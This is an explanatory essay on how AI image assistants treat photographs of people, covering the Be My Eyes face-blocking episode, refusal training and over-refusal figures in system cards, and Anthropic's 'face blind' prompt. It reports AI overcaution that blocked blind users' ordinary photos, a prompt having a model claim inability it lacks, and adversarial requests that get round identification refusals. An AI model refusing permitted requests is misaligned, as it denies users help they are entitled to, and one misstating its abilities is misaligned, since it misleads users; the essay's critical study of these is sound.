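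Blurring may also make simple tasks harder. Roboflow's *How Good Is Bing GPT-4 Multimodality* (2023) tested Bing on the same kind of hard-hat photographs, using ten images for each wording of the question. Bing counted the workers poorly, although many of its wrong answers were off by only one or two. It counted apples better, and Roboflow suggested that the blur might be the reason, since a face helps mark something as a person. The comparison is weak evidence, because workers on a building site differ from apples in many other ways and Roboflow had no unblurred version of Bing to test. Bing also tended to answer "12" when it counted several things, which a blur would not explain.

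### The Be My Eyes pilot

Blurring the face of the woman at the monument makes very little difference to most users, because they can look at her themselves, but a blind user may have uploaded the photograph to learn what she looks like.

Be My Eyes, a company founded in Denmark in 2012, runs an app through which blind people can show something to a sighted volunteer over a video call. According to OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*, the company began testing a version in early February 2023 in which GPT-4 took the volunteer's place, at first with a small group of employees. The company wanted the model to understand a picture as well as a volunteer would, for example by telling a user what was in the fridge and then suggesting something to cook.

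Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people piloted this tool, later called Be My AI, from March to early August 2023. By September the test group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. OpenAI, which reported these figures in its GPT-4V system card, used the pilot partly to learn how to release the model responsibly.

Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, was one of the early testers. Deccan Herald reported that he used the tool to tell shampoo from conditioner and shower gel in a hotel bathroom. On social media he found a picture captioned as a "woman with blond hair looking happy". The model described her as wearing a dark blue shirt and taking a selfie in a full-length mirror, and he could then ask about her shoes. By July 2023 the app had stopped describing people's faces to him, with a message that they had been obscured for privacy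 reasons. Mosen thought he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

In September, Be My Eyes went from blurring faces to blocking any image that contained one, David Redmond found when he wrote about the change for the charity Vision Ireland. Blind users described the change at the time in comments on AppleVis' *Introducing Be My Eyes' Virtual Volunteer* (2023), a podcast page on a site for blind users of Apple products. At first the app told them that a photograph had sensitive content, and one woman who had shared a picture of Prince Harry wondered whether he had posted a nude. By 15 September the app showed a new message saying that it had detected a face or a person.

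The comments also show how people who cannot see a picture experience a filter. The app blocked some photographs with people in them and described others, including a night-time selfie of three friends. Users suspected that their location was the cause, so they switched off location services and Wi-Fi, and one tried a VPN, which makes a phone appear to be somewhere else. None of this reliably helped. The woman who had tried the picture of Prince Harry photographed herself holding a funnel cake, to show her boyfriend in Britain what one was. The app blocked the photograph but described the copy she had sent through WhatsApp. A detector with a threshold could behave this way, because WhatsApp compresses pictures and a small change in the pixels can move a borderline score across the threshold. The users had no way to check that explanation, and a sighted person would at least have known that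 there was an arm in the picture.

Some of the losses were more personal. A man who had recently lost his sight got married during the weeks of the block. The day before the wedding, the app had described a family photograph so well that he could work out who everyone was from memory. When he tried the wedding pictures, the app blocked them. Another user had been going through old honeymoon photographs with his wife.

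Be My Eyes responded on 18 September with its statement on blurred faces. It argued that blind people needed descriptions, though not names, to check their own appearance and enjoy family photographs and social media. It also warned that the app might refuse some images altogether while the two companies looked for a solution, and called such refusals "unintended and unexpected consequences" of that work. It said it might not be able to restore full descriptions of faces in the short term.

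The app started describing faces again the next day, just as Redmond was about to record a podcast on the problem. Shortly before, Be My Eyes had issued what looked like an unrelated update to its privacy policy. When Redmond asked what had happened, the company's chief executive told him only that the feature was working. The speed of the change suggests that the companies altered a filter or a setting, since retraining a model usually takes much longer, but neither explained it.

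In the system card of 25 September, OpenAI acknowledged that testers wanted to know what people looked like, which a sighted person can learn "simply by standing in any public space or looking in a mirror". Because of the benefits to blind and low-vision people, it was designing safeguards that would let Be My Eyes describe faces and people without naming them. It hoped one day to let blind people identify others, as sighted people do, if it could deal with the concerns about privacy and bias. It called its refusals for pictures of people "fairly broad but imperfect".

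### The argument from equal access

The testers' objection is a strong answer to the argument from consent, at least for descriptions. The woman at the monument accepts that the people around her can see her face. If an app tells a blind man that she has grey hair and is smiling, he learns what everyone else in the square can already see. In Nissenbaum's terms, passers-by may normally have this information, and the app only extends it to someone who was shut out. Withholding the description does not protect the woman's anonymity, since grey hair and a smile do not identify her.

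The app's design strengthens the objection. A blind user whose photograph the filter had blocked could press a button and show the same scene to a human volunteer, who would see every face clearly. The filter therefore hid bystanders' faces from the model but not from strangers. The model could recognise far more famous people than a typical volunteer, and a company could store the photographs sent to it.

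Unlike a passer-by who glances at the woman and keeps only a memory, Be My AI sends her picture to a company in another country. How much this matters depends on what the companies do with the photograph. Be My Eyes' *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since 1 September 2026, allows the company's AI provider to use photographs only to answer the user's query, and forbids anyone to train AI models on them. Be My Eyes may still analyse the photographs to improve its services in other ways. Be My Eyes makes these promises to its users, and the woman in the picture will probably never read them.

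The argument from equal access was more awkward for OpenAI because it justifies more than neutral description. Sighted people also see at a glance roughly how old someone is and whether they look upset, while GPT-4V refused most questions about sensitive traits. Yet the app already described some of these traits. The newly married man was pleased that it had called him young and described a happy family gathering. Sighted people also recognise their friends, so the same argument would justify naming people the user already knows, but not strangers. OpenAI listed whether visually impaired people should receive special consideration among the questions it had not resolved.

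There is also evidence for caution. Redmond supported the return of face descriptions, but he reported that the app had once told him someone's name without his asking. "It recognises faces," he wrote. A model that describes faces for blind users has to receive those faces, so once the filter is gone, only the model's training and instructions stop it from naming people. The app had also described someone's hair as messy, which the person might not have wanted mentioned. Testers found that the model could make basic errors with great confidence, such as telling one of them about an item that was not on the menu. A blind user cannot check a description of a face by looking, as a sighted user could, and may repeat an error to the person concerned.

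Redmond compared the dispute to a taxi driver objecting to a guide dog. Society decided long ago that the blind passenger's need outweighs the driver's objection. He asked, but did not answer, whether the need for accurate descriptions should likewise outweigh the wishes of people who do not want a model to analyse their faces. The comparison is inexact because the driver can see the dog and complain, whereas a bystander usually doesn't know they have been photographed. But the bystander's burden is much lighter than the driver's if the app gives only a description and the companies keep their promises about storage.

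OpenAI made an exception for one product, Be My Eyes. This spared it from having to check whether each user was blind, which would have raised privacy problems of its own, but the exception doesn't help blind people who prefer another assistant.

### What blind users can get now

*Using Be My AI*, the Be My Eyes help page, gives the rule that came out of the dispute. The app can describe pictures with faces in them, but it cannot identify the people or give detailed information about them. For users in Illinois, however, the app blurs faces and does not describe them. Be My Eyes believes its descriptions comply with the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which it calls outdated, but it did not want to risk a lawsuit that could endanger the service everywhere else. The text calls the law 15 years old, so it dates from about 2023, and the exception may have changed since. During the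 September block, one AppleVis user had predicted this kind of geographical solution.

The exception depends on the user's location, although the law exists to protect the people in the picture. A blind woman in Chicago cannot get a description of her sister's face in a photograph from Ohio, while a user in Ohio can get one of a stranger in Chicago. The ACLU of Illinois, which led the campaign for the law, gives a more favourable account in *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)*, arguing that the Act keeps people in control of their own biometric data. A blind user who wants to know whether her sister is smiling does not object to that aim, but Be My Eyes could not be sure a court would distinguish her request from the uses of biometric data that the Act restricts.

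Elsewhere, people use the descriptions much as the testers had hoped. The American Foundation for the Blind asked people about their use of AI, and many of those who commented on Be My AI valued it for describing photographs. One person used it to write descriptions for social media, to match clothes and for "simply people-watching in my environment". Another preferred it to a volunteer for sensitive subjects. Volunteers are an incomplete substitute when a filter blocks a picture, because someone who wants to check a rash or a photograph from a date may not want a stranger to see it.

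*Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* describes how Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist, uses Be My Eyes to learn about her own appearance, which blurring had made impossible in 2023. Her pictures of herself raise no question of consent, but a model trained on conventional standards of beauty may pass those standards on to a user who cannot check its assessment by sight.

Image descriptions can still be inaccurate. In AFB's *GPT-4 Image Recognition* (2024), a blind reviewer praised the detail of the descriptions but found that the model nearly always mistook his guide dog's harness for a purse or some other leather object. When he photographed his living room with Seeing AI, another app that used GPT-4, it described two folded blankets as a towel and a storage box and mentioned a pair of glasses that wasn't there. He recommended having a second way to check anything important.

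By October 2026 Google, whose chatbot had once deleted pictures of people, was offering blind Android users a similar service. Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026) reports that the feature describes what the phone's camera is pointed at. In the same month, Mirchandani's *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand* (2026) reported on a University of Maryland study that found Be My AI often gave blind users a long answer when they needed one specific detail.

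## Training models to refuse questions about people

Refusal training, unlike a filter at upload, lets the photograph through and makes the model's answer depend on the question.

### How examples teach a model to refuse

A vision-language model assigns probabilities to possible answers to a question about an image. After the first stage of training, the most probable answer to "Who is she?" may be a name. In a second stage, called post-training, developers give the model examples that each contain a photograph, a question and the reply they want. The training adjusts the model's weights slightly so that this reply becomes more probable for that photograph and question, and for similar ones. After enough examples in which the reply is a refusal, a refusal becomes more probable than the name.

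The training examples have to show that whether to refuse depends on the question as well as the photograph. If developers trained a model only on refusals of questions about people, it might learn the simplest rule that fits them, refusing whenever a person is in the picture, and behave much like Bard's filter. Developers can prevent this by adding examples that pair the same kind of photograph with the request "Describe the scene" and a full description as the desired reply. Because the model learns when to refuse from examples, it can wrongly answer or wrongly refuse a question unlike any of them.

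The system card for GPT-4V is the main public record of how a company applied this method to photographs of people. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for identity, sensitive traits and ungrounded inferences. The examples of ungrounded inferences came from red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave. Human reviewers checked these examples before OpenAI added them to the training data. The desired reply to the question about personality type was "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."

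Red teaming can uncover requests that nobody would think to forbid. When testers asked an early version of GPT-4V to advise the woman in a picture, it focused on body weight and body positivity, although the request mentioned neither. Early versions also often produced stereotypes when testers made them choose between several options and explain their choice.

For requests about illegal acts, OpenAI produced examples more mechanically. GPT-4 picked the two most harmful phrases in a written request, and the researchers replaced each with a picture from the web. People then removed the poor results. The researchers also varied the system messages around the examples so that the refusal would not depend on one set of instructions. OpenAI did not describe how it collected examples for questions about identity or traits.

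### What OpenAI measured in 2023

OpenAI ran refusal tests, which measured the percentage of outputs that were refusals, and accuracy tests, which measured how often the model picked the right answer from five options.

The researchers studied identification with photographs of celebrities from two public collections, members of Congress, and employees who stood in for private people. After training, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

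The model refused 100% of the requests for ungrounded inferences. OpenAI also checked the style of these refusals and counted only concise ones as correct. The share of concise refusals rose from 7.5% to 50%. A long refusal is more likely to reveal something about the person. For example, a model that replies "I can't identify this senator" has revealed that the person is a senator.

The 0% accuracy figure adds little information beyond the refusal rate. If the model refuses 98% of the time and guesses at random among five names in the remaining 2%, it is right in 0.4% of cases, which rounds to zero. The figure also measures the model's answers, not its ability to recognise people. OpenAI separately charted how well the model could match a person to a reference picture and how well it could name prominent people from a single image. Refusal training may leave that ability in place, so someone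 who gets around the refusal may still get the name.

The result for private people is harder to interpret than the one for celebrities. A model trained on few captioned pictures of an employee would usually fail to name that person even without refusal training. Low accuracy on employees' photographs is therefore weak evidence that refusal training protects private people, although the refusal rate still shows that the model refused to answer.

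OpenAI did not state how many prompts it used, and a perfect score is weaker evidence when the test is small. A standard rule of thumb, at 95% confidence, is that a model that passes all of *n* independent tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n*. That is 3% for 100 prompts and 0.3% for 1,000. Even a small rate produces many failures in a popular product. If users asked a million identity questions and the model refused 98% of them, 20,000 would get some other reply.

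The system card also gives no separate refusal rate for people who deliberately try to get around the identification rule. OpenAI did guard against users who put a forbidden request in the image itself, using software that read any text in the picture and scored it for harmful content. That works for "How do I build a bomb?", but "Who is she?" is harmless without a photograph, so a score based on the text alone would probably not stop a user who wrote it across the picture.

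### Why the rule covered traits

OpenAI refused most questions about traits mainly because it was concerned about bias, and it cited earlier research on programs that analyse faces. Protecting anonymity does not explain these refusals, since telling a user that the woman at the monument is about 60 does not reveal her name.

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three companies' programs for classifying faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. These results show that a system can be very accurate for one group and often wrong for another. They don't measure how often current vision-language models make such mistakes, because the programs tested did a single task and are now many years old.

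The large gap appeared because Buolamwini and Gebru looked at skin type and gender together. Suppose a program is wrong about 34% of darker-skinned women and 2% of everyone else, and the test contains equal numbers of darker- and lighter-skinned men and women. A breakdown by gender alone would give an error rate of 18% for women, and a breakdown by skin type alone would give 18% for darker-skinned people. Neither would show that the errors are concentrated among darker-skinned women.

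OpenAI tested gender, race and age recognition on two public collections of faces, FairFace and Labeled Faces in the Wild. It published the results as a chart and reported that accuracy was similar across the three traits, which does not show that accuracy was similar across groups of people. The chart has bars for the lowest and highest scores for any race, gender or age, but they cover one trait at a time and could hide a gap for people with a particular combination of traits, like the one *Gender Shades* found.

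OpenAI also argued that a tool that performs equally well for everyone can still cause unequal harm, depending on how people use it. For example, a landlord who wants to reject applicants of a particular race could ask an assistant to sort their photographs. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes, but it would also make this discrimination more effective.

The argument for refusing is weaker when users ask about their own picture, or when nobody will make a decision based on the answer. A man who asks how old he looks in a portrait harms no one. OpenAI called its approach to ungrounded inferences conservative and hoped that the model might later answer questions about people in low-risk contexts. It also left open whether models should be allowed to infer gender, race or emotions.

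### Telling a description from a guess

Suppose the woman at the monument is frowning in bright sunlight. An assistant that mentions the frown is describing the picture, and a sighted user can check this by looking. Saying that she is angry is trait inference, and the sun would explain the frown just as well. Saying that she has a bad temper is an ungrounded inference about her character, because even if she was angry when the user took the photograph, that moment would not show how she usually behaves.

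A man near her is in a wheelchair. A good description includes the wheelchair, since leaving it out would give a blind user a false idea of the scene. "He is paralysed" is trait inference about his health, and it may be wrong, because people also use wheelchairs after breaking an ankle. "He can't work" is ungrounded. If the user asks whether the man could get up to the monument, the assistant can answer without a diagnosis by pointing out that there are eight steps and no visible ramp.

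The third case uses one of OpenAI's examples of an ungrounded question, "who is more dangerous?" The picture shows two men side by side, one in a suit and the other with tattoos on his neck. The assistant can describe both, but the picture does not support a choice between them, so any choice would probably rest on a stereotype. If the man in the suit were pointing a gun at the other, the picture would support a statement about immediate danger, but not about character, since he could be an actor or a police officer. A model that has learned to refuse any question containing the word "dangerous" would refuse in both situations.

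In all three cases, a rough test is whether someone could point to the part of the picture that makes the statement true. The frown, the wheelchair and the gun pass this test, and the bad temper fails it. The test is less helpful for age, because a user can point to grey hair and wrinkles, but these only support an estimate, and people disagree about those.

One solution is to answer such questions cautiously, as OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes for voices. It defines ungrounded inferences as those nobody could make from the audio alone, such as a speaker's intelligence or occupation, and sensitive trait attribution as inferences the audio could plausibly support, such as an accent. OpenAI trained the model to refuse the question about intelligence but to answer the one about the accent with a hedge: "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent." The model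 responded correctly to 84% of the test questions, up from 60% for an early version.

OpenAI classified race as a sensitive trait in photographs but as an ungrounded inference from a voice. If OpenAI applied its rule for voices to photographs, an assistant could say the woman at the monument looks about 60 but would still refuse to say whether she is intelligent.

### What later system cards report

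For images, OpenAI found no new risks in GPT-4o beyond those it had described for GPT-4 and GPT-4V. OpenAI (2025) published new figures on identification from photographs in its April system card for o3 and o4-mini. These o-series models reason at length before answering, and OpenAI trained them to think through its written safety rules as they do so. Such a model might work out that "Are these the same woman?" is a question about identity even though it does not ask for a name.

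This system card separates ordinary requests from adversarial ones. Higher scores are better. The results for o1, an earlier model, come from its latest version at the time.

| Test | o1 | o4-mini | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identification, ordinary requests | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Identification, adversarial requests | 77% | 88% | 95% |
| Ungrounded inference, ordinary requests | 95% | 95% | 99% |
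| Ungrounded inference, adversarial requests | 82% | 81% | 92% |

A single high refusal rate can hide failures on adversarial requests. All three models passed every ordinary identification test, but o1 failed 23% of the adversarial ones and o3 failed 5%. OpenAI did not describe the adversarial requests or say whether a failure meant a correct name, a wrong name or only a hint. The scores for ungrounded inference on ordinary requests are slightly below the 100% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4V, but the tests may have become harder.

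This part of the system card does not mention sensitive traits. OpenAI wrote that it had trained the o-series models to refuse identification and ungrounded inference, and it tested only those two kinds of refusal. OpenAI may have relaxed the rule on traits for photographs, as it had for accents, but the omission alone does not prove that it did.

Three months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced a different set of image tests for a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks for the user. The tests combined images with text to make requests that OpenAI's policies forbid, in six categories: hate, extremism, illicit activity, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content. No category covered identification or ungrounded inference. The model gave acceptable answers in 97.9% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the category.

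The closest replacement was a test of whether the agent would refuse privacy-invasive tasks. The agent correctly refused 98.5% of them. Under OpenAI's policy, the agent should not search online for or infer personal data that people strongly expect to be private. This policy could cover a request to find a stranger's address from an uploaded picture, but OpenAI did not report whether the test included photographs.

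OpenAI used the new image tests again in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). By April 2026, it had cut them to four categories in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), dropping illicit activity and attack planning because other tests already measured those harms. GPT-5.5 scored between 98.1% and 98.7% on the remaining four. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers the same four categories for a faster model. The vision section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, still uses the tests from ChatGPT agent and has no result for identification.

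OpenAI stopped including identification in its regular image results after the o3 and o4-mini card, at least up to GPT-6 Astra. It has often retired tests that its models almost always passed. That could explain why it dropped the ordinary identification requests, which all three o-series models refused, but not the adversarial ones, where even the best model failed one time in twenty. A company can keep a rule without publishing a test of it, so the missing results do not show that newer models name people. However, readers of these vision results cannot tell whether GPT-6 Astra resists adversarial identification requests better than o3 did.

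### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI also changed its general method of safety training with GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to help fully or to refuse, depending on the request. OpenAI found that this worked for openly malicious requests but was unreliable when the user's intention was unclear. It switched to "safe-completions", a method that assesses whether the answer is safe and trains the model to be as helpful as possible within that limit. In OpenAI's comparisons, GPT-5's reasoning model was safer and much more helpful than o3, especially on questions with both harmless and dangerous uses.

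OpenAI's examples for safe-completions came from biology and cybersecurity, where a model can explain a subject in general terms and leave out the dangerous details. Identification fits this approach less well, because a name has no harmless general version. An assistant that says "I can't name her, but she's a well-known Irish singer" has made her easy to find. It can still help in other ways, such as describing her clothes and naming the monument behind her. That description might have failed OpenAI's style test in 2023, when only short refusals counted as correct, but under safe-completions it would be better than a bare apology.

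The new method also reduces the need to guess why a user is asking. A journalist and a stalker can upload the same photograph with the same question, and the assistant cannot tell them apart. If it judges only the answer, it gives both the description but not the name.

### When training makes a model refuse too much

A model can score a 100% refusal rate by refusing every request. To learn whether training has taught it to refuse the right ones, a tester also has to measure over-refusal, which is refusing requests that the rule was not meant to stop.

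OpenAI tested GPT-4o on two kinds of requests about speakers in audio. The model was supposed to refuse to identify a speaker from the voice alone, but to answer if the speaker said a famous line, such as the opening of the Gettysburg Address, and the user asked whose words they were. The released model correctly refused 98% of the first kind and correctly answered 83% of the second, so it wrongly refused far more often than it wrongly answered. A comparable test for photographs would include the questions "Who is she?" and "What is she wearing?" about the same pictures and report both results.

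Even with some over-refusal, a trained model turns away far fewer legitimate questions than a filter that blocks images of people. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 uploads, 270 images contained a person but came with a question unrelated to identity, and the filter blocked 265 of them. If a trained model wrongly refused 5% of those 270 questions, it would refuse about 14. Its training also wouldn't lead it to reject the pictures without people that the filter blocked by mistake.

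Real over-refusal rates can be much higher than 5% on difficult tests. OpenAI published results for GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, on requests that combined text and images. The figures below are not limited to photographs of people.

| Model | Avoided unsafe answers | Answered harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 48% |
| o1 | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-4.5 | 99% | 31% |

GPT-4.5 wrongly refused about two in three of the harmless requests, while o1 answered nearly all of them and was only three percentage points worse at avoiding unsafe answers. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show exactly what caused the gap, but it suggests that safety did not require most of GPT-4.5's wrong refusals. OpenAI described accurate refusal boundaries as an ongoing challenge. In its next system card, for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI mentioned over-refusal among its image tests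 but reported only the scores for avoiding unsafe answers.

Some over-refusals happen because a model wrongly attributes a bad motive to the user. Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, studied requests in which the image and the text look harmless separately but may be dangerous together. One example would be a photograph of a woman's front door with the question "When is she likely to be out?" Existing models gave unsafe answers in 30% to 64% of such tests, so developers have good reason to train them to detect these risks more reliably.

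The researchers first tried to help a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by adding notes from an existing safety dataset about what the user probably intended. On 300 test inputs, the share of answers that began with a refusal rose from 12.9% to 45.0%, and the share that were both safe and helpful fell from 25.0% to 11.7%. Some notes described hidden motives that neither the image nor the text supported. Others gave the worst interpretation when an innocent one was just as plausible.

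These notes contain an unsupported assumption about the user, which is the same kind of mistake as an ungrounded inference about the person in the photograph. If someone uploads the family picture and asks what street the monument is on, nothing suggests that they are stalking the woman. A model that refuses because they might be denies the user an answer without evidence.

Deng and colleagues then wrote new notes that kept to the evidence, recording what was visible, what the user had written, what remained uncertain and which innocent readings were plausible. With these notes, only 12.1% of answers began with a refusal, and the share of safe and helpful answers rose to 41.7%. When the researchers gave the model notes that belonged to other inputs, that share was 23.3%. The improvement therefore came from accurate information about each case, and general reminders about safety did not have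 the same effect.

A deployed assistant will not receive such notes, so the researchers trained the model to work without them. They used two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher was given the notes, while the student wrote an answer from the image and the question alone. At every token, the training moved the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. The team used 1,447 of these safety examples, along with 2,500 ordinary dialogues to preserve the model's general abilities. Without the ordinary dialogues, the model's score on general image tasks fell from 54.5 to 46.1.

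The most direct evidence on over-refusal comes from MOSSBench, a collection of harmless requests that can look dangerous. The original model gave safe and helpful answers to 29.3% of them, and the trained student to 37.0%. Training with the old, speculative notes lowered the rate to 12.6%. VLGuard, an earlier safety-training method, scored 8.0%. Safety training can therefore make a model much less useful if the examples teach it to be suspicious.

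The study is limited evidence about commercial assistants because it used a small model, had another AI model grade the answers, and included requests about many subjects besides people in photographs. Even the best version failed most of the MOSSBench requests under the researchers' strict standard, which required both a helpful answer and full marks for safety.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, one of its largest models, handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, refused fewer harmless ones, and added fewer excessive or judgmental caveats. These results cover sensitive requests in general, and OpenAI did not give a separate figure for harmless questions about people in photographs.

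## Written rules, system prompts and what a refusal tells the user

A company can put a rule in the system prompt instead of training it into the model. Anthropic did so in July 2024, when it instructed Claude to respond as if it could not recognise faces. The instruction encouraged Claude to present a policy as an inability.

### How a rule in a system prompt works

When a user uploads a family photograph to a chat app and asks "Who is she?", the model processes the system prompt together with the picture and the question. If the system prompt forbids naming people, the model is less likely to give a name, as long as the company has trained it to follow such instructions. The rule doesn't change the model's weights, so it stops working as soon as the company deletes it from the prompt.

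OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source for cases where they conflict. Fixed rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, developers' instructions and users' requests. A user therefore can't cancel a system-level rule against naming people by typing "ignore your instructions". Instructions in images have no authority by default, so the model should also disregard a placard in the photograph that reads "name everyone here".

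A company can change a prompt within days. In September 2026 the programmer Simon Willison compared two of Anthropic's prompts in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) and found a long new section on lyrics. It had appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company, and Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence. That change came with a new model, but Anthropic also revises the prompts of models it has already released, and it updated Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt three months after the original.

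System prompts can also make up for weaknesses in training. In testing Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that the models handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and that child safety needed improvement in places. Anthropic largely dealt with both problems by updating the system prompt of its chat app.

Such a fix may not reach everyone who uses the model. Anthropic notes in *System Prompts* (2026), an archive of the prompts for its web and mobile apps, that updates to these prompts do not apply to its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. A developer who made a photo app with Claude in 2024 would have got the model without the instruction about faces. This limit is Anthropic's choice, since a company can also add its own instructions to developers' requests. OpenAI reserves the right to do so and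 warns that developers may not know that these instructions exist or what they contain.

### The "face blind" instruction

Willison (August 2024) reported in *Anthropic Release Notes* that Anthropic had begun to publish its system prompts, starting with versions dated 12 July. The prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5 had seven sentences about faces, roughly 160 words in all. An August 2025 copy of Anthropic's *System Prompts* preserves the full text.

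It begins, "Claude always responds as if it is completely face blind." People with face blindness, a real condition, can see a face and tell that it is smiling, but they have trouble recognising whose it is. Claude can therefore describe the woman at the monument in detail but may not name her.

Under the instruction, if an image contains a face, Claude "never identifies or names any humans in the image". Read literally, this forbids naming someone even from a badge on their jacket, which a face-blind person could read. The wording doesn't settle whether Anthropic intended that. Under a separate sentence, Claude should respond normally if the image contains no face, so the rule doesn't cover a footballer photographed from behind with a surname across the shirt.

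Claude must also not imply that it recognises anyone, or mention details "that it could only know if it recognized who the person was". A refusal such as "I can't name her, but her second album was better" breaks this rule even though it doesn't name the person.

Claude may ask the user who the person is. If the user supplies a name, Claude can talk about the named individual "without ever confirming that it is the person in the image". If Claude confirmed correct guesses and rejected wrong ones, a user could find the name by elimination. For example, if the user knew that a woman in a photograph was one of 20 colleagues, 19 questions would always be enough to identify her. Five would be enough if Claude said whether she was in a group of names, because each answer could halve the list. The rule therefore works only if Claude treats right and wrong guesses alike.

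This can leave a user's honest mistake uncorrected. A user might upload a picture of one singer, give the name of another and ask when she died. Claude can answer about the named singer, but it can't point out that the picture shows someone else. It can start with "If this is her" to answer without confirming the match.

Anthropic also forbade Claude to imply that "it can use facial features to identify any unique individual". The rest of the instruction has Claude withhold a name or a hint about one person, but this part conceals something about Claude itself and is the hardest to defend as honest. The final sentence reinforces it by telling Claude always to reply as if it could not recognise people from images. Someone who really could not would be truthful in answering no to "Could you recognise her if you wanted to?", but the same answer from Claude may be false.

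### When Anthropic removed it

The archive shows the instruction in Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 prompt of 22 November 2024, in the version for conversations with images. Anthropic had removed it by 24 February 2025, the date of the first prompt for the next model, Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's general advice on declining requests changed over the same period.

| Model and date of prompt | Instruction on faces | How Claude should handle a request it declines |
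| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 3.5, July 2024 | "Face blind" | Tell the user that it can't or won't do the task, without apologising |
| Sonnet 3.5, October and November 2024 | "Face blind" | Help with the likeliest harmless version of the request |
| Sonnet 3.7, February 2025 | None | Don't say why, and offer alternatives where possible |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, 2025 | None | Don't say why, but state which parts it can't or won't do |
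| Opus 4.7, April 2026 | None in the rules on refusals | Keep a conversational tone |
| Opus 5, November 2026 | None in the rules on refusals | Decline only if there is a concrete, specific risk of serious harm |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a page with an Indonesian title and an English prompt. In the same month, Anthropic was telling developers that Claude refuses to name people in images. The prompt's standard for declining, a specific risk of serious harm, seems too high to justify that rule, since telling a user which prime minister is giving a speech creates no such risk.

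The most likely explanation is that Anthropic now relies on training for this rule. Its statement to developers covers models used through the API, which don't receive the app's prompt, so something else must make them refuse. Anthropic may never have depended on the prompt alone. Even in 2024, the prompts for two older models that also accept images, Opus 3 and Haiku 3, lacked the "face blind" text. Willison wondered at the time whether Claude might be better with faces through the API than it had seemed, which would have suggested that the prompt was the main reason for the refusals.

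An unpublished instruction could also have replaced the old one. In the prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, Anthropic lists reminders that it may send to Claude during a conversation when a classifier (a program that sorts messages into types) detects something or another condition is met. One is called "image_reminder", but the prompts give neither its wording nor its trigger, so it might concern faces or something else, such as explicit pictures. Willison also found that Claude Fable 5.1 followed detailed rules for ending a conversation that were missing from its published prompt. When asked, the model said that the rules came from a separate block of instructions that depends on which features are switched on, although a model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence.

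### The public rules in 2026

Anthropic's guide for developers lists seven limitations of Claude, the first of which is that it refuses to name people. Most of the others are weaknesses, such as inaccurate counting and mistakes with very small images, so the list makes the refusal look like another weakness, although the word "refuses" shows that it is a policy. The rule also binds customers, so a developer who gets around Claude's training with a wording that makes it name strangers is still using Claude for something the guide prohibits.

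OpenAI's rules are harder to find. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec has a privacy section that covers private information about people, but none of its examples involves a photograph. A request to name the woman at the monument might count as a request for private information, and a request to name a film star probably would not, but readers have to infer this themselves. OpenAI notes that the public version may not include every detail of its policies, so a more specific rule could exist.

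*OpenAI Updates Model Spec with U18 Teen Safety Principles for ChatGPT* (Dicki, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since added principles for users aged 13 to 17, in a December 2025 update. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), published in March, still calls the Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

Ordinary users are more likely to read the help page. In September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* listed ten limitations, including medical scans, rotated text, panoramic pictures and chess positions. None concerned people or faces, so a user who read the page would not learn that ChatGPT might refuse to say who was in a photograph.

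This fits poorly with OpenAI's commitment in the Model Spec to give people "transparency into the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior", mainly through the Spec itself. OpenAI trained its models to refuse to identify people in photographs and described this in system cards in 2023 and 2025, but few users read those. Users can't learn from the help page whether the rule still applies or whether OpenAI has dropped or narrowed it. If it still applies, it should be on that page.

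### "Can't" and "won't"

A company might have several reasons to make its assistant say "I can't recognise people" when in fact it won't. Anthropic gave no reasons for the "face blind" instruction, so any suggested here are guesses.

If an assistant says "I can't identify this person" about strangers but "I won't" about celebrities, users will soon learn that "I won't" means the person is famous. Pretending to recognise nobody avoids revealing this. Claiming inability also discourages argument. A user who hears "I won't" may offer reasons, invent an emergency or try another wording, and OpenAI's adversarial tests suggest that such attempts sometimes work.

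A company may also worry that users would trust the model too much. If Claude said it could recognise some faces, users might treat a guess as a reliable match, or take its silence about a name they had supplied as agreement. The company could also have a legal motive. The court in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* asked whether Meta's data could identify someone, and a company facing a similar claim would not want its own product to tell users that it can identify people.

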